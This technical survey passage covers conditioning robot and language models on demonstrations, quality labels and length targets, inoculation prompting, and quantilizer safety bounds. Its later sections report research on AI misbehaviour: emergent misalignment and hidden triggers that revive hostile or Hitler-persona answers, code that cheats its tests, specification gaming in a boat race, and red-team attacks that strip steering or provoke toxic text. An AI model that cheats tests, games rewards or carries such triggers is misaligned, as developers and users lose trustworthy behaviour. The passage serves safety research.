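A goal image shows how a task should end. A demonstration also shows the steps in between, which helps with tasks such as copying a drawing or folding a sweater in a particular way.

Developers can train a model on demonstrations, as in imitation learning, or include one in a trained model's input at run time. A demonstration given at run time affects the model only while it remains in the input.

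The software places the recorded observations and actions before the current observation, and the model continues the sequence in the same manner. To train the model to do this, developers pair recordings of the same task. One recording is the condition, and the model learns to predict the actions in the other. The objects are usually in different places in the two recordings, so copying the actions from the first exactly would give a high loss.

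### Prompt Decision Transformer and Gato

*Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) puts a few steps of a demonstration, each with its return-to-go, before Decision Transformer's usual history. In one experiment, a simulated half-cheetah had to run at a specified speed. The model trained on 35 speeds and then received demonstrations of five others. Two demonstration steps were enough to beat the alternatives without prompts. Increasing this to 40 steps improved the score only from −45 to −34, where closer to zero is better.

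Fine-tuning a similar network on equally little data worked less well. MACAW, a method built for quick fine-tuning, needed 256 steps to reach its best published score, which the prompted model beat with five steps. But these tasks differed only in speed or direction, which a few steps can reveal. The prompted model failed to generalise on ML10, a more varied set of robot-arm tasks.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) used demonstrations on a larger scale, training one network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. A quarter of the training sequences began with part of another episode of the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of the episode and worked much like a goal image. At run time, Gato received the start of a successful demonstration and reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 tasks.

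Gato had trained on all of those tasks, so the demonstration only had to identify the right one. Reed and colleagues hoped to use demonstrations for new tasks too, but Gato's input held only 1,024 tokens. A 400-step recording from the real stacking robot averages about 62,000 tokens, so only about 7 steps would fit. They instead fine-tuned Gato on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, plus some simulated ones, after which it succeeded 60 percent of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green recordings succeeded 0.5 percent of the time. *RoboCat* (2023) followed Gato's training procedure and still needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations to fine-tune on each new real task.

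### Continuing a learning history

Models trained on pairs of equally good recordings learn to match an example, not to improve on it. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead trained a transformer on complete learning histories. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded each run from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. The transformer learned to predict each action from the episodes before it. Because later episodes in a history tend to be better, the model can predict their actions well only if it also predicts the improvement.

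One test used a dark room of 9 by 9 squares, where the agent earned a reward for reaching a square it could not see. The trained model started with an empty history, explored, and used the rewards from earlier episodes to find the square more reliably in later ones. In a harder version with an invisible key and door, it did nearly as well as possible on combinations of key and door locations that were mostly unseen in training. The model's input had to cover two to four episodes, because a shorter history does not show enough of the improvement from one episode to the next.

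Laskin and colleagues also filled the model's input with episodes from players ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. Algorithm Distillation improved on all of them until it was close to optimal, and it reached that level sooner when the episodes were better. A model trained only on expert episodes improved slightly and then stayed near the level of the episodes in its input.

The trained model also learned faster than the algorithm it had copied, although the original algorithm ended up slightly better. The faster learning may be partly due to how Laskin and colleagues sampled the histories. In one experiment, they kept only every tenth episode, so performance improved more quickly within each history, and the model learned to improve more quickly too.

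This requires a lot of data. Laskin and colleagues used 2,000 to 4,000 learning histories per type of environment. Long episodes also make the input very long. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) reports that the ability is unstable and can fade as training continues, when the network starts to rely on information memorised in its weights. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), identifies the mix of histories in the training data as the critical design choice.

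### The red cup on the left

*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to describe Algorithm Distillation as posterior sampling. The model in effect weighs the possible tasks by how well they fit the history, then acts as the original algorithm would on a task drawn with those weights. The same reasoning applies to a single demonstration *d*. If the new scene does not reveal the task *g*, and the demonstration matters only for identifying it, then

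**P(a | s, d) = Σ P(g | d) × P(a | s, g)**

where the sum runs over the possible tasks, and P(g | d) is proportional to P(g) × P(d | g).

Suppose a red, a blue and a green cup stand in a row from left to right, and a demonstrator puts the red one on a tray. The task could be "move the red cup" or "move the leftmost cup". Both fit the demonstration, so P(d | g) is 1 for each, and the choice between them depends on how common each kind of task was in training. If three quarters of the training tasks selected cups by colour and a quarter by position, "move the red cup" gets a weight of 75 percent and "move the leftmost cup" gets 25 percent.

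In a new scene, the blue cup is on the left and the red cup is on the right. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly takes the red cup three times in four. A user who meant "leftmost" therefore gets the wrong cup in most attempts, even if the robot handles the cup perfectly.

A second demonstration helps only if the two readings predict different actions. If the red cup is again on the left, the weights stay at 75 and 25. If the red cup is in the middle and the demonstrator still takes it, "leftmost" no longer fits, and its weight falls to zero if the demonstrator never makes mistakes. Real demonstrators do make mistakes. If they take a wrong cup 5 percent of the time, choosing either wrong cup equally often, the "leftmost" reading keeps a little under 1 percent. The two demonstrations still don't show whether any red cup will do or only this particular one.

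Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2026) tested robots in scenes where several tasks were possible, so the robot had to use the demonstration to choose one. Their method adds five points to each step of the demonstration to mark where the gripper goes next in the camera image. The model learns to predict such points for its own run before it predicts an action. The baseline, an earlier model, ICRT, receives only the observations and actions.

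| Unseen real tasks | ICRT | With predicted paths |
|---|---|---|
| Poking a named toy | 48% | 72% |
| Picking up an object and placing it | 23% | 60% |

(In the second row, picking up the right object without placing it correctly counts as half a success.)

Extra demonstrations did not clearly help. On the task of placing a tomato in a grey bowl, the new method scored 55 to 65 percent with one demonstration, 70 percent with two and 65 percent with three. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so these differences could easily be due to chance. More demonstrations could also fix only some of the errors. In 8 of 20 failures on this task, the predicted path led to the wrong object or container. In the other 12, the robot had the right target but failed to grasp or place the tomato.

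### Many tasks or many demonstrations

Training on only a few tasks does little to teach a model to use the details of a demonstration. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated drawing robot. The robot trained on up to 2,000 computer-generated figures, then had to copy new ones drawn by people, with the board turned to a different angle. When the total number of recordings was fixed, training on more figures with fewer examples of each worked better. The error on new figures kept falling until training included about 1,000 figures. In a simulated kitchen where the tasks recombined familiar steps, a few hundred tasks were enough.

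With enough variety, a demonstration specified the task more fully than the other conditions did. Drawing error was 81 percent lower with a demonstration than with a picture of the finished figure. In the kitchen, the robot given a demonstration had up to 20.8 percent more success on two-step tasks than a version given instructions in words. The gain was largest when the second step had never followed the first in training. The robot given a demonstration also performed comparably to a fine-tuned π0.5, although it had no large-scale pretraining.

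The result reversed when Patel and colleagues trained real robots on just three ways of folding a sweater. Each version attempted each fold 25 times.

| Fold | Successes with words | Successes with a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 24 | 19 |
| Right sleeve | 25 | 25 |
| Bottom up | 25 | 15 |

In all ten failures on the last fold, the robot carried out at least part of a different fold, often quite skilfully. Patel and colleagues suggest that the task was harder to identify because of irrelevant differences between demonstrations, such as their length or the sweater's position, which a short phrase does not contain.

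GEN-1.5, a robot model from Generalist AI, has been tested both with a single demonstration and with further training. gmagazine reports that it succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on ten tasks after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. After ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task, at least 25 times as much, it succeeded in 83 percent. The ability to learn from one demonstration appeared after eight months of pretraining on physical interaction, without any training aimed at it. IoT Tech News describes one of the company's explanations, that physical work is full of repeated cycles, which a model can learn to detect and continue. The company acknowledges in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that the tasks are simple and short.

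### Retrieving a movement and correcting it

A user does not have to choose the demonstration by hand. In Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, a program searches a library of recordings at every control step. It first selects recordings with a similar instruction and starting scene, then finds the moment in them that best matches the current positions of the objects and the robot. The recordings can come from a different robot or a human hand, so the model adds a learned correction:

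**robot's movement = retrieved movement + correction**

If the recorded hand moves 10 cm to the right but the robot's wider gripper would then hit the cup, the model might add a correction of −1 cm. It learns such corrections from pairs of recordings in which the hand and the robot do the same tasks. After that, a user can add a task without further training by adding recordings to the library.

Park and colleagues tested this on pushing a T-shaped block to new angles, using recordings from a differently shaped pusher. They also tested it on new two-armed tasks, using recordings from another robot.

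| Method | Block, new angles | Two arms, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No recordings from the other body | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Training on both bodies' recordings | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Replaying the retrieved movement | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Retrieving and correcting | 34.9% | 31.5% |

The correction doubled success with the block. On the two-armed tasks, most of the gain came from the retrieved movement itself, and the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

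Park and colleagues trained a real robot on 25 paired recordings of opening a cabinet, then added ten human-hand recordings for each of two new tasks. Success rose from 10 to 80 percent for placing a bottle in a box and from 0 to 30 percent for closing the cabinet, with each rate measured over ten attempts. Without retrieval, the robot repeated the cabinet-opening movement whatever the task.

Park and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a comparable model takes about 24 GPU-hours per task, and that recording robot demonstrations by remote control takes about 18 times as long as recording a hand. They do not report how well a model fine-tuned on each new task would have performed, so the savings may come with a lower success rate. The method also needs recordings with tracked movements, not just video, and is less reliable when the two bodies move at very different speeds. *ICI-VLA* (2026)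 instead divides demonstrations into subtasks, so that the retrieved example matches the robot's current phase.

### Goals, movements and flaws

All these robot tests change the layout between the demonstration and the attempt, so exact copying usually fails. But a model may succeed without identifying the goal, by following the demonstration step by step and adjusting each movement to the new positions.

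Patel and colleagues found evidence of this in their model's attention. As the robot drew, attention moved along the demonstration to the part that matched the current drawing. When they erased some of the drawing midway, attention returned to the matching earlier part and advanced again from there. In the kitchen, attention moved between events such as grasping and placing an object. Removing the recorded actions from the demonstration made the drawings less accurate, so the model used the actions as well as the images.

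Following an example this closely can spread its flaws. When Xu and colleagues gave an expert-trained model a random demonstration, it performed poorly, although its input also contained a target return. A model trained only on random behaviour did not improve when shown an expert. Smaller flaws did less damage in Patel and colleagues' drawing test:

| Demonstration | Drawing error |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.43 |
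| Slowed by a quarter | 3.64 |
| Shaky | 3.69 |
| With three pauses | 4.26 |

Algorithm Distillation could improve on a weak example because it was trained on histories in which weak episodes led to better ones. The other models were usually trained to predict actions from behaviour as skilled as the demonstration, so a poor demonstration cued poor actions.

A model can also follow a good demonstration too closely. In 25 of the 35 failures that Park and colleagues examined in the block task, the robot moved the block towards the goal but never finished the push. When they blocked part of the model's attention to the retrieved demonstration and reran those 35 attempts, 8 succeeded. The same change made 14 of 35 successful attempts fail, so the model still needed the demonstration.

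Tests on unfamiliar tasks have mostly changed the objects or combined known skills. Nguyen and colleagues' robot scored 67 percent on new pick-and-place tasks with familiar objects and 53 percent when the object to pick up was new. Patel and colleagues also used kitchen tasks made up of familiar steps, and they call for a test of whether one demonstration can teach an entirely new kind of movement. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, Generalist AI says that showing GEN-1.5 a task is more like reminding it of something than teaching it something new.

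## Quality labels and target lengths in language models

Text is easier to label than robot recordings. A web page comes with an address, and a program can score its sentences and measure its exact length in tokens. Writing text also involves none of the luck that made requests unreliable in the gambling task. Developers can therefore label documents or answers, train a model on all of them, and then request the label they want.

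CTRL, a language model from 2019, used labels for the source of a text. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels as codes taken from the structure of web text, such as a page's address or its section of Reddit. Quark's developers (2022) scored the model's own outputs, trained it on them with a token for each reward level, and then sampled with the token for the highest level. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) relates this method to Decision Transformer. SteerLM (2023) combined several labels, each with its own level, so that a user could ask for a very helpful answer with little humour.

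### A label before every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, moved such labels into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Their method, conditional training, has five steps:

1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code.
2. Score each piece with a reward model, a program that rates how acceptable it is.
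3. Put a "good" token before the piece if the score reaches a threshold, and a "bad" token if not.
4. Train the model to predict the whole sequence, as in ordinary pretraining.
5. At run time, start with the "good" token and block the "bad" one.

They tried this on three tasks.

| Task | How the program scores a piece | What counts as "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding offensive text | Estimated probability that the sentence is toxic | At most 0.00056 |
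| Avoiding personal information | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character | None found |
| Writing tidy Python code | Violations of the PEP8 style guide per character | None found |

The threshold for offensive text was so strict that only about the safest 5 percent of sentences counted as good. Most of the text labelled "bad" was therefore harmless.

The label depends only on the piece, so P(good | piece) in the identity from the first section is either 1 or 0. An exact model that starts with "good" would write only good pieces, and so would an exact model trained on the good pieces alone. Labels may still help because the network also learns grammar and facts from the other pieces, much as π0.7 learned from clumsy demonstrations.

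### Five ways to use the scores

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other uses of the same scores. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They measured general ability by how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Labels it "bad" | Best overall balance of clean output and ability |
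| Filtering | Discards documents with a low average score | Clean output, but the largest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes its words less probable | Large improvement on toxicity, small on code style |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | Slightly cleaner output, clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below expectation | Much the same |

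With ordinary pretraining, the average toxicity of the model's output was 0.0141. Conditional training reduced it to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. Filtering did better than conditional training only on code style. On HumanEval, a test of whether programs work, conditional training did no better than filtering or the two regression methods, and all five alternatives to ordinary pretraining fell behind it on at least part of the test.

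Korbak and colleagues then had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts meant to provoke bad output. It wrote 20 new prompts in each of ten rounds, building on the ones that had worked best. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models' scores for toxicity and personal information were as low as a tenth of ordinary models' scores. But the scores rose with each round without levelling off, so a more persistent attacker would have raised them further.

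### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers usually pretrain on unlabelled text and correct the model's behaviour afterwards. Korbak and colleagues compared using labels throughout training with adding them only later, keeping the total amount of text the same. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when only the last 1.6 billion tokens had labels, and 0.0023 when only the last 330 million did. Attacks widened the gap, and the model with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach a score that a model with late labels reached after one.

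Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it unlearns bad behaviour. However, the models with late labels also saw fewer labels, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Adding the two new tokens to a finished model also made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, nearly a third of the shorter run.

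### Sources and critiques in pretraining

A source label takes even less work to produce than a score, because no program has to judge the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address before its text, then removes the addresses near the end of training so that the model also works without them. The paper reports that this speeds up pretraining by as much as 33 percent. Adding a suitable address at run time can also reduce harmful output.

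The label can also make the model worse at inferring the source from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial languages whose structure was fully known. Models trained with labels did worse when a prompt was too short to show which kind of text it came from, and caught up when the prompt was longer.

Developers of large models have adopted the idea anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose training documents begin with their type, language, domain and source. After 3.8 trillion tokens, its developers stopped training it to predict these labels but left them in the input. In *MAPLE* (2026), a model trained on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent predicted unseen articles better than one trained without the labels.

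Cui and colleagues used a language model to rate documents on style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then put an overall quality label, from "low" to "high", at the start of each rated document. They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, labelling only part of its data, mainly mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. Labelling raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.8 to 50.2, but lowered the score on one set of science questions by 2 points. When they continued training an existing model, labelling matched the performance of ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less computing, including the computing used for the ratings.

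The gain depended on requesting the label. Without it, the model performed about as well as an ordinary one, as the identity would suggest, because an unlabelled request samples from the whole mixture. An ordinary model still performed worse when its prompt included the same labels.

Labels helped less in later stages. When Cui and colleagues gave extra mathematics training to a model already trained on 18 trillion tokens, its score on the MATH benchmark fell from 77.6 to 66.1 without labels and to 69.6 with them. Replacing the labels with critiques of one or two sentences raised the average on a general mix of data from 53.1 to 55.7, although the MATH score dropped by 5 points.

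### A control input that the text cannot change

A label at the start of a document has to compete with everything that follows it. Castillo and colleagues explain the problem with a model trained on a mixture of sources *f*, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, its prediction of the next token *x* after a context *c* is

**P(x | c) = Σ P(x | c, f) × P(f | c)**

The second factor is the model's estimate of the source. Whoever writes the context can shift this estimate, possibly with just a few sentences in the style of Reddit. Making *f* an input removes this factor from the formula, but if the label and the context are both ordinary text, a network can still learn to give more weight to the context than to the label.

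Castillo and colleagues therefore built a model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate input for labels. To create the labels, they ran another language model over short segments of text and recorded which of its internal features were active. They grouped similar features into 844 labels, each with a description in words. An encoder processes the labels, and the part of the network that writes text can read the encoder's output but cannot change it. They also spliced unrelated documents together to make the labels more useful than the earlier text for predicting what came next.

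Castillo and colleagues tested the model by steering it towards a concept and letting attackers try to remove that concept by adding text to the user's request. One attacker was a language model that revised its text up to eight times. The other learned by trial and error. For comparison, they fine-tuned an existing model, Pythia, on the same steered conversations, with the concept in the prompt.

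| Model | Steering left after the revised attack | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, concept given by examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, concept described in a sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, concept as an instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, concept as SteerLM-style levels | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, kept only 26 percent of its steering under attack when the concept was in its prompt. The concept and the attack were in the same text stream, so the model had no firm basis for prioritizing one over the other.

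The separate input protects only against attacks through text. Attackers who could write directly into the network's internal layers weakened the steering about as much as they did in other models. Mancelle-3B also scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 35 percent against 39 percent for Pythia and 57 percent for Qwen. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating the same data almost ten times. They repeated data partly because labelling enough fresh text would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining itself.

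### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Sometimes every available example of a useful skill also shows an unwanted habit. For instance, the programs in a dataset may all pass their tests by cheating. In 2025 two teams proposed inoculation prompting, which means adding a request for the habit to the training examples and leaving it out when people use the model. The request works like a "bad" label written in words, but one sentence can cover a whole dataset, and no program has to score each example.

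*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt instead contained an instruction about capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model gave about 60 percent of its answers in Spanish. When the Spanish instruction was added to the Spanish half of the training data, the model answered in French.

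Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the habit less surprising. Suppose the original model answers in Spanish with probability 0.001, or 0.9 when told to. The loss on a Spanish answer is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training with the instruction does little to make the model answer in Spanish more often in general. Capital letters remain surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

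Their tests mostly support this. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can become hostile or deceptive on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it, and so did a longer one saying that the model's code often has subtle errors. A close copy of the longer instruction that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" protected about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The same method worked less well with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

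In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of data, including programs that cheat, flattery and toxic replies. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted habit before training usually protected better against learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. One result fits the explanation less well. The instructions against cheating still worked on Qwen 2, although none of the four had made the original model cheat. With two of them, a model trained entirely on cheating programs wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Here the model may have learned the link between instruction and habit during training.

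The method is also sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Safety training can also interfere. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to elicit harmful behaviour, possibly because the original model refused. The most effective of ten rewordings was an instruction to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

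### When the habit comes back

An inoculated model has still trained on the bad examples, and other prompts can bring the behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that had made earlier models claim to be Hitler whenever a question asked for a certain answer format. Their inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models for their names, requesting that format.

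Without inoculation, 31 percent of the answers named Hitler. With it, seven of ten trained models named him in at most 1 percent of answers when they had no system prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100 percent. In some models, it also rose substantially with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". In a separate test with insecure code, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" was enough to produce hostile answers, though not from the original model.

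The training data explain much of this. If every bad example has the instruction and no example has a similar but harmless one, nothing in the data shows where the bad behaviour should stop. The network then generalises from the instruction to prompts that resemble it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to revive a behaviour put the network in an internal state close to the one from training. Similar wording was a weaker predictor. (The evidence is a correlation, from two behaviours in one family of models.)

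Developers can also create such triggers by accident. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary conversation, with no inoculation prompt. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22 percent when the system prompt asked for the answer as Python text. The code format had become a label that triggered misaligned answers, and a standard safety test would have missed this.

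Training a model on its own outputs can reduce the leakage. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. After training, the inoculation prompt brought out misaligned answers 22 percent of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 12 percent when GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar but harmless prompts had no effect. The benefit did not carry over to every model, but it matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models, where a model presumably learns from its own attempts.

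Another remedy is to include training examples that show the model when not to produce the behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps a small set of clean examples and gives them varied neutral prompts instead of the inoculation prompt, which reduced average leakage. Using the same neutral prompt for all of them was less effective and, in one test, made leakage worse.

A third approach replaces the English instruction with a new token that users cannot easily type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), typing the English label back brought out misaligned answers 12 to 32 percent of the time. A trained token reduced this to at most 8 percent, though one of the three models lost part of the behaviour it was supposed to learn. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), however, English synonyms for the token often triggered the behaviour anyway, and so did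 prompts that negated it.

### Asking for a length

Unlike quality, length is a direct test of whether a language model can follow a numerical target. Length matters most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and cost more to run the longer they write.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with reinforcement learning instead of labelling existing answers with their lengths in hindsight. They rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the length stated in the prompt. The model, also called L1, traded length against accuracy smoothly on a wide range of tasks and outperformed S1, an earlier method of length control. With 1.5 billion parameters, it also beat GPT-4o when both reasoned at the same length.

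A reward like this does not force the model to match the requested length exactly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every token above or below the requested length subtracts 0.0003. Writing 500 tokens too many then reduces the reward by 0.15, so it raises the expected reward whenever the extra reasoning increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. A larger penalty would bring lengths closer to the request but cause more wrong answers on hard problems.

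The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes another reasoning model trained with L1's rewards. The model trained for about 300 steps with a reward for matching the target length, then for about 100 with a reward for staying under it. It used five limits between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, whereas L1 had trained on lengths from 100 to 4,000.

Staying under a limit is a much weaker test than matching a length. A model that always wrote 900 tokens would respect all five limits without using the number. As with target returns, evaluators have to request many different lengths to measure controllability. They also have to check the length of each answer, because answers of 500 and 1,500 tokens average 1,000 although neither is close to it.

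### Keeping bad text or removing it

Developers disagree about whether bad text belongs in the training data. One argument for keeping it is that a model needs examples of toxic text to recognise and avoid it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Maini and colleagues in which toxic training data led to safer models. In its own experiments, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved the model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones.

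One argument against quality labels is that users can request any kind of text that has a label. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, recommends readable tags, like the age ratings on films, because users and auditors can see what they mean. The same article demonstrates using the tags to turn a model into a very unhelpful chatbot. Korbak and colleagues' models likewise tended to write toxic text after the "bad" token. A company that runs its own model can block that token, but people who download the model can remove the block.

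Filtering pretraining data may work better for withholding knowledge than for preventing a tendency. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from pretraining, and the model resisted later attempts to restore the knowledge. The paper suggests that filtering works less well against toxicity because insulting someone takes no precise knowledge. A model that has never read an insult can pick up the habit from a few examples, but it won't learn a laboratory procedure from so few.

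Recognising a dangerous subject may not require training on it either. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed only the relevant words from training documents. The filtered models could still identify texts about the missing subject, and they were easier to train to refuse questions about it. Removing whole documents worked less well. The proposed explanation for the filtered models' results is that they only have to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't help with toxicity, because most of the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones.

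Labels therefore seem better than removal for tone, style and ordinary quality, since the model can still learn other things from the labelled text. Removal is safer for knowledge that would be dangerous for anyone to have, especially if the developer plans to release the weights. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests combining the two approaches by adding good examples, putting ordinary accounts of misbehaving AI into a clearer context, and filtering out only the most harmful material.

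## What else a demanding target selects for

Most users of a conditioned model ask for its best behaviour by specifying a high return, a quality score of 5 or the "good" token. This also selects for whatever else tends to accompany high labels in the data, including luck, scoring errors and cheating. That matters for the common safety argument that conditioning is safer than maximising a reward.

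Reward maximisers sometimes find behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a boat-racing game in which a trained agent kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race. A conditioned model seems less likely to discover such tricks, because it imitates recorded behaviour. The argument has four premises:

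1. Harmful behaviour is rare in the recordings.
2. The model has learned the recorded probabilities accurately.
3. Asking for a high target makes a harmful episode more likely only by a limited factor.
4. The model predicts behaviour and has no aims of its own.

If all four premises hold, harm stays rare. Developers can partly check the premise about the recordings by inspecting them, at least for harms that people recognise. The other three need more support.

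### Quantilizers and the 1/q bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, designed the quantilizer around the idea of a limited factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share *q*. With this example distribution, it imitates people when *q* is 1, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser that can only choose among actions people might take.

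In a deterministic environment, a return-conditioned model does nearly the same thing. Let b(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under the behaviour policy, and let *q* be the share of recorded trajectories that meet the target, all from the same starting state. For a trajectory that meets the target,

**P(τ | target met) = b(τ) ÷ q**

Every other trajectory has probability zero, so no trajectory becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. An exact model that reads the whole history produces trajectories with these probabilities if the environment is deterministic. Adding up the harmful trajectories shows that the total probability of harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/*q*.

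Suppose 1 recorded run in 10,000 breaks something valuable. A model asked for a return in the top tenth will break something in at most 1 run in 1,000. If only 1 run in 1,000 reaches the target, the limit rises to 1 in 10. The rate reaches these limits only if every harmful run meets the target. If breakages are unrelated to the return, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. A maximiser has no such limit, since it will break something every time if the highest-scoring run involves doing so.

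The bound also limits how much flaws in the score can matter. Suppose the recorded runs do harm that the score misses, averaging 0.1 points per run, and the top tenth of runs have an average score of 95. The missed harm in that tenth averages at most 1 point, so true performance averages at least 94. In the top thousandth, the missed harm could average 100 points, so even an average score of 100 would guarantee an average true performance of only 0.

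Carey restates Taylor's proof that some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy when the score can overstate true performance by any amount but can understate it only by a limited amount. Without that limit, hidden benefits in some recordings could offset hidden harm in others, making the average look harmless. Selecting by score might then keep only the harmful recordings, so plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

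The factor also applies to a single choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and labelling individual actions creates a similar difficulty. In RECAP, about 40 percent of the robot's own attempts usually counted as positive. If that share held in every situation, asking for "positive" could make an action up to 2.5 times as likely. Over 20 separately labelled actions, the factor for the whole sequence could reach 2.5²⁰, or about 91 million, which is too large to rule anything out. Guidance with β = 2 would raise the limit for one action from 2.5 to 6.25.

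### How bad luck breaks the bound

When the environment involves chance, even an exact model can exceed the bound. Suppose half of all episodes fall behind schedule through bad luck. The rest reach the target with ordinary actions. An episode that has fallen behind can reach the target only through a dangerous action, which the behaviour policy takes 1 time in 1,000 in that position. In 2,000 recordings, the expected numbers are:

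| | Episodes | Reached the target | Used the dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Behind schedule | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

About half the recordings reach the target, and 0.05 percent contain the dangerous action. The bound therefore suggests that at most about 0.1 percent of the model's episodes will be dangerous. This matches the rate among the successful recordings, where one in 1,001 is dangerous.

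But the model cannot control whether it falls behind, which happens in half of its episodes. Every recording that reached the target after falling behind used the dangerous action, so a model that conditions on the target again at each step takes that action whenever it is behind. Half of its episodes are therefore dangerous, 500 times as many as the bound suggested. Half of all recordings reach the target, but only 1 in 1,000 of those that fall behind do, so at that point the factor is 1,000 instead of 2.

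These numbers are only an illustration. In the gambling example, misleading luck lowered the average return. Here it also removes the safety guarantee.

Labels that average out luck do not solve the problem, because even a correct label reflects only the return, which leaves out the danger. An episode that has fallen behind reaches the target 0.1 percent of the time on average, so the dangerous action has a large positive advantage and the ordinary one has a slightly negative advantage. A model asked for "better than usual" would again take the dangerous action every time.

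Lowering the target after a setback helps if the new target is low enough. Lee and colleagues' procedure chooses a new target at every step, but it may not lower the target enough. With κ at 10, the procedure multiplies the probability of the highest possible return by about 22,000 relative to the lowest. If those are the only two possible results after falling behind, it chooses the higher one as the target 96 percent of the time, although that return's recorded probability is only 0.1 percent.

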